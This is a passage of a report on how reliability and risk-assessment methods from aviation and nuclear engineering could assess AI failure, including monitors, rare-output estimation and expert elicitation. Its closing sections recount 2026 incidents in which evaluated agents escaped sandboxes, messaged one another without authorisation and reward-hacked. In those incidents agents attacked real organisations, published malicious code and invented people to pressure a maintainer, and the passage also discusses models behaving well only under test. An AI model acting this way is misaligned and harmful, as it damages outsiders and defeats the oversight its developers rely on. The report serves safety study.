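A successful development method might justify such a belief. With no other information, if a method has succeeded in all n previous projects, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten projects, the chance that the next product falls short is still 1 in 12. This calculation is generous because it assumes that each earlier product met the extreme reliability target, which takes a very long time to confirm.

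Conservative Bayesian inference makes the dependence on prior belief explicit. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that assessors can seldom justify a full probability distribution for the failure rate, but they may be able to defend one statement about it, such as being 80% confident that it is below some value. The method uses whichever distribution consistent with that statement gives the most pessimistic answer. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that when a test produces few or no failures, filling in the rest of the distribution by assumption risks "dangerously unsound reasoning".

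Suppose assessors want 95% confidence in a rate below 10⁻⁹ and can defend some level of prior confidence that the rate is below 10⁻¹⁰. The worst distribution puts that much probability exactly at 10⁻¹⁰ and the rest just above 10⁻⁹, where a bad system is hardest to tell from a good one. The failure-free testing they need is then:

| Prior confidence that the rate is below 10⁻¹⁰ | Failure-free hours needed |
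|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 billion |
| 90% | 830 million |
| 95% | None |

In the last row, the whole claim depends on the prior. In the middle row, strong prior confidence cuts the 3 billion hours by more than 70%, but the remainder is still infeasible for aircraft. For road vehicles, where required rates are less extreme, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that high prior confidence could make the necessary testing feasible.

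Evidence that a program has no faults doesn't weaken as the target becomes stricter, because a fault-free program never fails from a fault, however long it runs. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini argued that careful development and proof are evidence for a program's "probability of perfection", the probability that it has no faults, rather than for any particular failure rate. If engineers have good grounds for 99% confidence that a short program is perfect, the same 99% applies whether it runs for an hour or a billion hours. Few people could claim such confidence in a learned component, which usually makes some errors even on its developer's own tests.

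Littlewood and Strigini report that some practitioners they respect think attaching probabilities to design faults wastes resources and tempts engineers into self-delusion, while others consider it infeasible and cite this in support of aviation's system of assurance levels. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone calculates it, and that it is useful to find out how little confidence the evidence supports. A regulator can then openly accept a higher risk or refuse to approve the system.

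### Why learning makes it harder

The levels used for conventional software assume that engineers write down what the program should do, trace each requirement to code, and run tests that exercise the code. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, specialists from two helicopter manufacturers and an avionics company, explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* why these steps don't work for learned components. A learned component's intended behaviour comes partly from its training data, so there may be no requirement that states it. Engineers also cannot trace a given requirement to the numbers in a neural network that implement it. Because every input exercises all the network's units to some degree, a single test case can achieve 100% coverage while revealing almost nothing about the network.

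Testers have to rely on statistics, and a component's failure rate depends on the inputs it receives. Suppose a vision system fails on one in 100 images taken in freezing fog and almost never on others. If one test image in a million shows freezing fog, this weakness adds 10⁻⁸ to the measured failure rate per image. On a northern route where one image in 1,000 shows it, the same weakness adds 10⁻⁵, a thousand times as much. A test set of any size can give the wrong failure rate if its mix of inputs differs from the mix in use. For a general-purpose AI agent, nobody knows that mix in advance, because users keep finding new things to do with it.

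Retraining undermines the evidence from earlier tests. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even in conventional software, a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it makes the program. They see no way to regain confidence except to run the repaired program for a long time. A programmer's repair leaves most of the code unchanged, but further training may change every parameter in a network, so engineers cannot easily identify a part whose old test results still apply.

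*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes work that uses a vehicle's safe operation before a software change to support claims about its safety afterwards. Some of this work must assume that the change was an improvement, which a sceptic would dispute. A developer can also deploy in stages, starting with few vehicles and adding more as safe operation accumulates. This limits the harm while the evidence is weak, but it takes time, which is a problem for AI developers who replace a model within months.

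### What aviation authorities accept

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with "learning assurance", which extends development assurance to data and training. Applicants must document their datasets, test the model on independent data, and put numerical bounds on how well its performance carries over to new inputs. They must also show that the model in the aircraft behaves like the one they trained, because the aircraft may use different hardware.

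Even with this evidence, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA at first excluded learned components from the two most demanding assurance levels, A and B, which apply to software that could contribute to catastrophic or hazardous conditions. It also restricted applicants to supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and required them to finish training before the component entered service.

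In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. On 3 June 2026, it published a draft third version of its concept paper (EASA, 2026). EASA says the draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, and "advanced automation", where the human user may be somewhere else or absent. Both additions bring the guidance closer to current AI agents. The draft was open to comment for ten weeks, and neither it nor the November proposal is final law.

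The FAA, by contrast, works from individual applications. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude, replacing a calculation that needed more computing power. The pilot can ignore the advice, so the function needed only level D. Collins described the network, its training data and its operating conditions, and the FAA agreed on what evidence would show compliance. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA's first approvals will cover only models that stay fixed after deployment.

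A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards in the United States and Europe, has been preparing a standard known as ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft in its *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025), and SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. The planned first release covers only levels C and D because the committee had not agreed on guidance for A and B. EUROCAE's list of work gave June 2027 as the target date for a separate report on reinforcement learning.

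The FAA thinks the draft standard puts too much emphasis on how developers build a model and too little on the finished product. The agency wants applicants to show, among other things, the model's expected error, how much its output changes when an input changes slightly, and whether the data cover all the valid inputs.

Level C software can at worst contribute to a major condition, which is limited to 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. Showing that rate with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 failure-free hours, which 100 aircraft could fly in a year. The authorities' restriction keeps learned components in the range where testing can still provide substantial evidence, although the authorities did not derive it from this calculation. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute the restriction to limited operating experience and a lack of accepted methods.

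### Proofs and monitors

A mathematical proof can cover every input in a range, including those no tester would try. The best-known attempts at such proofs for neural networks concern ACAS Xu, which advises drones how to avoid other aircraft. Its advice came from a very large table, and researchers compressed an early version of that table into 45 small networks. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and direction of the other aircraft, and scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

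*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a program for proving statements about these networks. Each network has 300 internal units, each of which either passes its input on or outputs zero. In principle this creates 2³⁰⁰ combinations to check, but the program splits a unit into its two cases only when the proof requires it. The researchers proved, for example, that many of the networks would never rank "clear of conflict" first among the instructions within a specified range of encounters where another aircraft was directly ahead and approaching. The program also found an input that violated another property.

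Proving that each instruction is sensible does not prove that the aircraft will avoid a collision. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype Is Unsafe*, examined whole encounters and found some that ended in collisions, even under generous assumptions such as perfect sensors and an intruder that flew straight. Their result illustrates Littlewood and Strigini's warning that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, and the description may leave out something important.

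Large language models are much harder to verify because they have billions of parameters, their inputs are long texts instead of five measurements, and the property to be checked is harder to define. Engineers can define "directly ahead and approaching" with a few inequalities, but nobody has an equally exact definition of an output that serves an unintended aim.

Engineers can instead require less reliability from the learned component. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Separate safety equipment had to provide the rest of the protection. In AI, the monitors proposed by Bloomfield and Rushby could do this for tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing it. A monitor can also enforce a "viability domain", a region of safe operation defined by a few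 outside measurements, much as a vet can judge an animal's health from its temperature, breathing and pulse.

Suppose a learned component gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 hours, and the whole system must do so no more than once in a billion hours. A monitor that checks the component's output may then miss only one dangerous output in a million. To show this by testing, engineers would need the monitor to catch about 3 million dangerous outputs without a miss. The component would take 3 billion hours to produce that many in normal use, so this test is as impractical as testing the whole system directly. Testers can create dangerous outputs artificially, but these may differ from the real ones. A monitor's main advantage is that engineers can make it simple enough to prove correct.

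A simple monitor works for some of the things an AI agent does. A short program can block every network connection not on an approved list, and engineers can verify that program to a conventional standard. They cannot write a similarly short program to decide whether a thousand lines of new code contain a deliberate weakness. Developers may use another language model for that job, but then the monitor is itself a learned component.

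### Estimating rare outputs of language models

Researchers have also tried to estimate failure probabilities that are too small to measure by ordinary sampling. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied how often small models, with up to four layers, would choose a particular next token (a word or piece of a word) when their inputs came from a precisely defined distribution. The true probabilities were between about one in a billion and one in 100,000. They established these probabilities with more than 4 billion runs, then tested whether other methods could get close with about 65,000.

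One method, importance sampling, samples more heavily from inputs likely to produce the rare output and corrects for the bias. If testers draw a certain type of input 1,000 times more often than it naturally occurs, each hit on that type counts as a thousandth of a hit. The other method fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and extrapolates to the rare output. Importance sampling was more accurate, and both methods did better than counting hits in a random sample. But importance sampling will underestimate the risk if the search never finds the inputs that trigger a behaviour.

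*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) studied larger models and more realistic failures, such as giving help with dangerous chemistry. A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so every query has its own probability of producing the bad behaviour. This probability is tiny for most queries but much higher for a few. The paper measured it for each query in a modest sample and found that the highest values followed a regular pattern as the sample grew. Extending the pattern made it possible to forecast the highest probability in a set of queries up to 1,000 times larger, even when the behaviour had not appeared in ordinary testing.

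Most of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured result. That is useful to a company deciding whether a model is ready for millions of users, but coarse by aviation standards, since the FAA's tolerance for catastrophic conditions is a factor of three. The forecasts also assume that future queries will resemble the sampled ones, and a new type of user could send queries that don't.

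### What would replace the flight hour?

A failure rate counts failures per unit of exposure, meaning a set amount of use. Aviation uses the flight hour, though Littlewood and Strigini note that a rate per flight might make more sense for flight controls, because dangerous failures are most likely during take-off and landing. They recommend the probability of failure on demand for equipment that acts only when something else has gone wrong, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown system.

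None of these units fits an AI agent neatly:

| Unit | Where it would suit an AI agent | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Hour of operation | Continuous work, such as managing a network | A faster agent does more in each hour |
| Action | Commands that can each cause harm | Harm may come from a series of harmless-looking actions |
| Task | Jobs with a clear beginning and end | One task may take a minute and another a week |
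| Opportunity for serious harm | Access to weapons information or control systems | Someone must recognise every opportunity |
| Trained model | Flaws that all copies share | There are very few models to count |

If the failure probability stays constant, a per-hour limit is simple to convert into a per-action one. An agent that takes 600 actions an hour would have to fail less than once in 600 billion actions to meet the aviation limit. The number of copies makes a bigger difference. A million copies running continuously accumulate 8.8 billion hours a year, so at the aviation limit they would cause about nine catastrophes annually. They would match the lifetime flying hours of the 1,000 aircraft described above in 60 hours. A developer would therefore do better to start with a tolerable number of catastrophes per year for the whole deployment and work back to an hourly rate for each copy.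 Allowing one catastrophe in 1,000 years across the million copies would require a rate of about 10⁻¹³ per hour, 10,000 times stricter than the aviation limit.

Even that calculation doesn't show how failures might cluster. If every copy reacts badly to the same news event, a million failures could happen on one day after years without any. A system with scattered failures could have the same long-run average, but emergency services could cope with its failures far more easily. When copies share flaws, it is more natural to count each trained model as one trial. Ten models without a catastrophe would then be ten successful trials, and the formula for previous projects would still give a 1-in-12 chance that the eleventh fails.

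All these rates assume that the model fails in tests as often as it would in use. Littlewood and Strigini make this a condition of any prediction from test data. A misaligned model with evaluation awareness could violate it by behaving well whenever it recognises a test and waiting for a real opportunity to misbehave. Even 3 billion test hours without a failure would then put no bound on how often the model fails in use.

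Testers can still measure how often the safeguards fail once a model tries to defeat them. The probability of harm is the probability of an attempt multiplied by the probability that the attempt succeeds. If nobody can estimate the first number, a cautious developer can set it to one and estimate the second by instructing a model to attack. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the developer can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such attempts would succeed. This figure applies only to attackers no more capable than the model tested, and only if that model was really trying.

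## How can a failure scenario be judged credible without frequency data?

A cautious developer can assume that its model will attack, but it still has to decide which attacks to plan for. Engineers in older fields have faced the same problem with accidents that had never happened, and they use several methods to judge whether such an accident is credible.

### Mechanisms, precursors and experiments

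The most basic test is to describe the accident as a chain of steps and check each one separately. If any step is physically impossible, the scenario is not credible. During the Manhattan Project, some scientists worried that an atomic bomb might set the atmosphere alight. This could happen only if fusing nitrogen released energy faster than it lost it, and calculations showed that it would not. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, written by a former ExxonMobil risk assessor, recounts that the physicist Arthur Compton had decided to leave the project if the probability was above 3 in 1,000,000.

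The essay also notes that the oil industry treats a reactor explosion as "credible" but not a meteor strike on the plant. Both have a clear mechanism, so a mechanism shows only that a scenario is possible. Planners also need evidence that it is likely enough to matter.

Precursors, events that complete part of the chain leading to an accident without causing it, are one source of evidence. The stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 was a precursor of Three Mile Island. Since 1979 the NRC has searched operating reports for such events and calculated how close each came to damaging the core. Suppose ten events in 4,000 reactor-years each had a 1-in-1,000 chance of ending in core damage. The estimated rate would be about 2.5 accidents per million reactor-years, even if none of the events damaged a core.

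Precursors can also weaken the reasons for excluding an accident from the design basis. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the pressure. NRC staff later estimated the chance of core damage over the preceding year at about 6 in 1,000. A hole there would have caused a leak, not a gross rupture of the vessel, but designers had excluded ruptures partly because they trusted inspections to catch such damage.

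Experiments can show that a step in a failure scenario actually happens. In 1970 and 1971, engineers in Idaho simulated a pipe break in a small, electrically heated mock-up of a reactor, and most of the emergency water flowed out through the break instead of reaching the core. The mock-up was too unlike a power plant to prove that a real reactor would do the same, but the result made the failure credible enough to become a central issue in the AEC's hearings on emergency cooling. In larger tests with a nuclear core, which began in 1978, the water reached the core and the fuel stayed cooler than the models had predicted. The first experiment justified investigating the failure, but it didn't provide enough evidence to estimate its probability.

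### Screening frequencies

Regulators also set numerical levels below which an event needs little or no analysis. The main American figures are close to one another, but they measure different things:

| Guidance or rule | What the frequency describes | Screening level per year |
|---|---|---|
| NRC review plan, accidents near a reactor site | A release that exceeds the siting dose limits | About 1 in 10 million, or about 1 in a million if qualitative arguments show that the true figure is lower |
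| Department of Energy (DOE) safety standard, man-made events outside a facility | The event itself, such as an aircraft crash | 1 in a million if calculated conservatively, 1 in 10 million if calculated realistically |
| NRC draft guidance of 2026 | The initiating event | 1 in a million |
| Federal rules for the proposed Yucca Mountain waste repository | An event that could affect the repository | 1 in 100 million |

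In the DOE standard, the two levels are similarly strict because a conservative calculation deliberately overstates the frequency. The 1994 version also warned against using one in a million as an absolute cut-off for accidents in a facility's own operations. If a rarer accident was physically possible, analysts still had to examine what would prevent it or limit the harm.

No operating record is long enough to confirm a frequency of 1 in 10 million per year, so analysts build the estimate from parts that do have records. For aircraft passing overhead, the NRC's review plan multiplies the crash rate per mile by the number of flights and the plant's effective area, then divides by the width of the airway. With 4 crashes per 10 billion miles, 50,000 flights a year, an area of 0.02 square miles and an airway 10 miles wide, the result is:

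(4 × 10⁻¹⁰) × 50,000 × 0.02 ÷ 10 = 4 × 10⁻⁸ per year

That is below the level at which the plant would need special protection against a crash. But the formula assumes that crashing aircraft come down in random places, and a hijacker would aim for the plant.

### Known and unknown odds

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. He used "risk" for cases where people know the odds, either from calculation, as with dice, or from a long record, as with fire insurance. He used "uncertainty" for cases where they do not know the odds. Whether a new kind of machine will act against its makers is a question of uncertainty.

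The same probability can describe a known frequency or a person's ignorance. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. A person might give a 50% chance of drawing red from either. After ten red draws in a row, with each ball put back, the chance for the first urn is still 50%. For the second, someone who began by treating every mixture as equally likely should now say about 92%. The original 50% for that urn reflected ignorance of the mixture, so it should change quickly as evidence arrives. An expert's probability for an unprecedented accident also mostly reflects ignorance. A single figure does not show this, so the expert also has to state how far the estimate might be off.

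### Keeping experts' disagreement

The NRC's 1990 study of severe accidents at five American plants, known as NUREG-1150, relied on expert judgement for questions that neither records nor experiments could settle. One concerned the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania: if the core melted through the bottom of its vessel, would the molten material spread across the floor and melt through the steel shell of the containment? The study used a formal procedure, called structured expert elicitation, for such questions:

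1. The analysts chose questions that had a large effect on the risk and little data behind them.
2. They recruited panels with different backgrounds and trained the members to express beliefs as probabilities and to recognise biases such as overconfidence.
3. The panels reviewed the evidence, and each expert then analysed the question independently.
4. The experts discussed their analyses as a group. Each then gave a probability distribution, a range of possible answers with a probability for each part, in a separate interview.
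5. The analysts averaged the distributions with equal weights and recorded each expert's reasoning.

Averaging experts' distributions preserves disagreement that averaging their best guesses hides. On the Peach Bottom question, some experts thought failure of the shell was nearly certain and others thought it very unlikely. If three experts say 95% and three say 5%, the average of their guesses is 50%, which none of them believes, but the average of their distributions has peaks near 95% and 5%. The analysts ran their risk model many times, drawing from the distributions on each run, so the final results reflected both views.

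NUREG-1150 gave a mean core damage frequency of about 4 in 100,000 per reactor-year for accidents starting inside the Surry plant in Virginia, with a 90% range from 0.7 to 13 in 100,000. For earthquakes, it reported separate results from two rival hazard studies. The mean was about 12 in 100,000 with figures from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and 2.5 in 100,000 with those from the Electric Power Research Institute, an industry body.

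The NRC, the DOE and the industry institute then sponsored the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) to find out how experts should handle such questions. In its 1997 report, the committee concluded that many of the pitfalls were in procedure rather than seismology. A SSHAC study therefore separates two roles that experts often mix. A proponent argues for a particular model, while an evaluator must weigh every serious model, including those of rivals. The most demanding studies hold workshops on the data, the competing models and the preliminary results, and a review panel follows the work throughout.

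The evaluators do not have to agree. Their task is to represent the centre, body and range of informed opinion, usually with a logic tree, which gives each model a branch and a weight. Suppose three models predict how often shaking will exceed a plant's design:

| Model | Weight | Frequency per year | Contribution to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.6 in 100,000 |
| B | 30% | 4 in 100,000 | 1.2 in 100,000 |
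| C | 10% | 50 in 100,000 | 5 in 100,000 |

The mean is 6.8 in 100,000, and nearly three-quarters of it comes from the model the evaluators trust least. The median is only 1 in 100,000. A regulator who saw just one of these figures could not tell that the decision depends on model C, or that more research on model C would be the best use of money.

The choice of mean or median can decide whether an event must be analysed. In 1996 a panel of ten earth scientists estimated how often a volcanic intrusion would cut through the Yucca Mountain repository. Their combined mean was 1.5 in 100 million per year, with a 90% range from about 0.05 to 5 in 100 million. The mean was just above the screening level of 1 in 100 million, so the DOE had to analyse the eruption, although much of the range was below that level.

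### "Remote and speculative" in court

American courts have ruled on whether an agency may ignore a scenario because nobody can calculate its probability. The National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions, but they may leave out effects that are "remote and speculative". When the owner of the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California applied to store used fuel in casks at the site, the local group San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace asked the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to consider a terrorist attack on the casks. The NRC refused, arguing that an attack was too far removed from the licensing decision, that an analysis without a probability would be meaningless, that the law did not require a worst-case analysis, and that a public review was the wrong place for security information.

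In *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. NRC* (2006), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected all four arguments. It found the NRC's position hard to reconcile with the agency's own efforts to protect plants against terrorists. It also held that being unable to quantify the risk did not excuse the NRC from assessing it in other ways.

The Third Circuit disagreed in 2009, after New Jersey's environmental department had asked for a similar analysis before the NRC renewed the Oyster Creek plant's licence. The court held that the law covers only effects with a reasonably close causal connection to the agency's decision, and that a terrorist's independent choice breaks that connection. It added that the NRC had already studied severe accidents and concluded that sabotage would do no more damage than those accidents. The NRC then considered terrorism in environmental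 reviews only for facilities in the Ninth Circuit.

The Third Circuit's main argument was about cause, so it did not need to decide how probable an attack was. An AI developer could not easily use that argument for a misaligned model, because no outsider's choice comes between training and the model's behaviour. The Diablo Canyon case also shows that considering a scenario need not stop a project. The NRC studied an attack on the casks, found no significant environmental impact, and won when the group challenged that finding in 2011.

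### Carrying the methods over to AI

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) applies the step-by-step test to misalignment. It divides the route to a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, including that people will be able to build AI systems that can plan and act strategically, and that some of these systems will seek power in harmful ways. The author originally multiplied his probabilities to get about 5%, then raised his estimate to more than 10% in 2022. He warns that the result may depend on the number of premises, because people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability. At 80% each, six premises give 26% and twelve give 7%, even if the twelve describe the same chain in more detail. He also treats his result as a lower bound, since a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true.

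*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) bases its method on nuclear risk assessment. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), assessors using this method work through a standard list of a system's capabilities, its knowledge, the tools and access it has, and the areas of society it could affect. They trace paths forwards from the system to possible harms and backwards from harms to their causes. They then place each risk in a band and write down their assumptions. The list makes it harder to overlook a hazard, but assessors still rely on judgement to estimate the probabilities.

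Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop of 22 experts, explain why the nuclear method fits AI poorly. The method works best when engineers can list all the ways a system can fail, which they can't do for general-purpose AI. Test scores show whether a model has a capability, but not how likely anyone is to use it or how much harm would follow. Most current risk models also assume that their inputs are independent. This is seldom justified, and a model with ten inputs has 45 pairs that might be linked.

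Analysts have more evidence about cybercrime than about most AI risks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine types of attack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. Past attacks supplied a baseline without AI. Experts then estimated how each factor would change if attackers had an AI system able to solve test problems of a given difficulty.

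Nine cybersecurity experts made the estimates for one model, which covered ransomware attacks on small companies. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They discussed one another's reasons in a workshop and then answered again. For the other eight models, the estimates came from a language model simulating five experts with different backgrounds.

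The calculation preserves the experts' disagreement by drawing every factor in a run from the same expert. Suppose one expert's figure is twice another's for each of the four factors, so that the products of their four figures differ by a factor of 16. If the analysts instead picked an expert at random for each factor, high and low figures would partly cancel, and only one run in eight would match either expert's product.

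In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of late 2025 increased the expected damage. The experts disagreed most about quantities such as the number of attackers, and the disagreement grew as the assumed AI became more capable. Some experts were poor judges of their own uncertainty. An expert whose estimate is far from the group's average should usually give a wider range, but the correlation between that distance and the width of the range varied from 0.08 to 0.8. For the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. In some cases, the human panel's estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times larger than the simulated experts' estimate. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

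Their method also needs a baseline above zero. If no amateur hackers currently attack uranium-processing plants, multiplying their number by any factor still gives zero. An entirely new threat would need a different method, and there is little more of a baseline for a deliberate attack by a developer's own model than for amateur attacks on these plants. The problem is milder for biological weapons. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that cyber experts can consult decades of incident reports, whereas biosecurity experts mostly have to reason about attacks that have not occurred.

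Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested simulated panels by hiding an AI agent's score on a set of hacking tests and asking a panel to estimate it from other agents' scores. For two leading models, the estimates' correlation with the true scores was between 0.91 and 0.98, but the panels' ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases. When the simulated panels repeated three studies of human experts, their answers differed most from the experts' on the questions where every panel was least certain. One large gap came from ambiguous wording and closed when the researchers clarified the question. Predicting test scores well does not show that these panels can judge unprecedented events, where planners would most want their help.

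Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader survey for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asking 272 AI specialists about 24 kinds of risk over the five years to 2030. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. On average, the specialists gave each of 18 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody added new safeguards. They gave AI misalignment about a 17% chance, or 9% with practical safeguards. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, but it could also mean a loss of more than $100 billion, so these are not probabilities of mass death.

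For dangerous AI capabilities, the average was 21.5%, with a confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. This interval describes uncertainty about the panel's average, and individual answers varied much more widely. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed most about the likelihood of catastrophic outcomes, especially for risks with no historical rate, such as misalignment. The respondents were also specialists in the risks they rated, and earlier research found that such specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do.

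### False precision and easy dismissal

Critics of elicited numbers can point out that a calculation is only as good as the argument behind it. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) asks what to believe when a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument being sound, then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

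Suppose an analysis puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being wrong, in which case the catastrophe has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening. The possibility of error alone then adds a risk of one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. A screening level of 1 in 10 million therefore requires more confidence in the analysis than most analysts could defend. TEPCO's calculations, for example, left out flooding. Companies may also manipulate their estimates. Koessler and colleagues warn that a company that must stay below a risk limit has a reason to produce low ones.

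Refusing to give numbers also causes problems, because somebody still has to decide. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned against launching in the cold. Those engineers had no large statistical trials either. The paper argues that rough, disputed probabilities from experts are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is one of the options. A manager who calls a disaster "speculative" and carries on has in effect judged its probability acceptably low, without giving a figure that anyone can challenge. Harms that have never happened are the easiest to dismiss this way. But accepting every rough number could let a large enough imagined disaster justify banning almost anything. The paper replies that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are far from tiny.

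The objection to false precision is stronger when experts' probability estimates are used to exclude a scenario than when they only help planners decide which scenarios to study first, because exclusion depends on the estimates being accurate at very low values. A developer could therefore admit a scenario when every step has a plausible mechanism and precursors or experiments support the most doubtful steps. It could exclude a scenario if a step is impossible, or if even the experts' highest estimate is below a threshold set in advance. Under that rule, a scenario with estimates split between 5% and 0.001% would stay on the list, and the developer would know which disagreement to investigate.

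## Which AI failure scenarios have evidence behind them?

Before 2026, most of the evidence about misaligned AI came from experiments and argument. In July 2026, AI agents (language models that carry out long tasks by operating a computer) broke into the systems of a company that had no part in their task. By early August, two more organisations had reported attacks by agents they were testing. Chris Painter told senators that policymakers need reliable facts about what people have observed AI systems doing (*Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, 2026).

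The evidence for AI failure scenarios falls into four grades:

- **Observed outside tests:** an agent has affected real people or systems.
- **Observed in tests only:** the failure has appeared in a simulation.
- **Induced on purpose:** researchers have trained a model in a way they expected might go wrong, and it did.
- **Argued from theory:** nobody has seen the failure, but there are reasons to expect it.

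Almost all the known cases in the top grade began as tests, but they belong there because their effects reached outsiders. The grades rank scenarios by strength of evidence, not by danger. A model secretly planning for years to gain power would be among the worst failures, yet that scenario has the least evidence behind it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest case began as a routine OpenAI evaluation of how well several of its models could attack software. The evaluation used a set of exercises called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity to measure the models' full ability. It meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another.

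OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how agents reached the internet on 8 July and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and the next day connected it to the break-in.

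Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI examining about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents did and wrote. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found an unauthorised way to exchange messages. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

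The agents' written reasoning suggests that they only wanted to pass their exercises. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They had already worked out their flags by cheating, but they expected an automated scorer to reject flags obtained that way, so they searched Hugging Face for clues about the scorer. OpenAI's scorer did not check how flags were obtained, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

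Some agents wrote that the attack was out of bounds but joined it anyway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that paused over this. Another agent then told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI names four patterns behind the incident: cheating to earn rewards (reward hacking), persistence on tasks that seem impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting one another's goals.

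The attack also had precursors. In May, agents in training left notes for one another and reached the internet against OpenAI's intentions, and an internal team noticed some of this. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to discover that agents in an evaluation were using a shared service as a message board. On-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue. A week later, the agents' traffic brought the service down. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way out. As with the stuck valve at Davis-Besse, people had seen much of the sequence beforehand, but the warning did not reach those who could have acted on it.

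### The cases at Anthropic and AISI

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that across six of 141,006 test runs, models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, bringing the total to seven runs. All seven were hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

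The models behaved differently when they encountered real systems. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. It recognised that the company was real in all four runs but continued. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public library of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it within about an hour. An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

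The third report came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, between 25 and 28 July. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented people to press its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

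Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These rates are hard to generalise from because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions for others working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used them.

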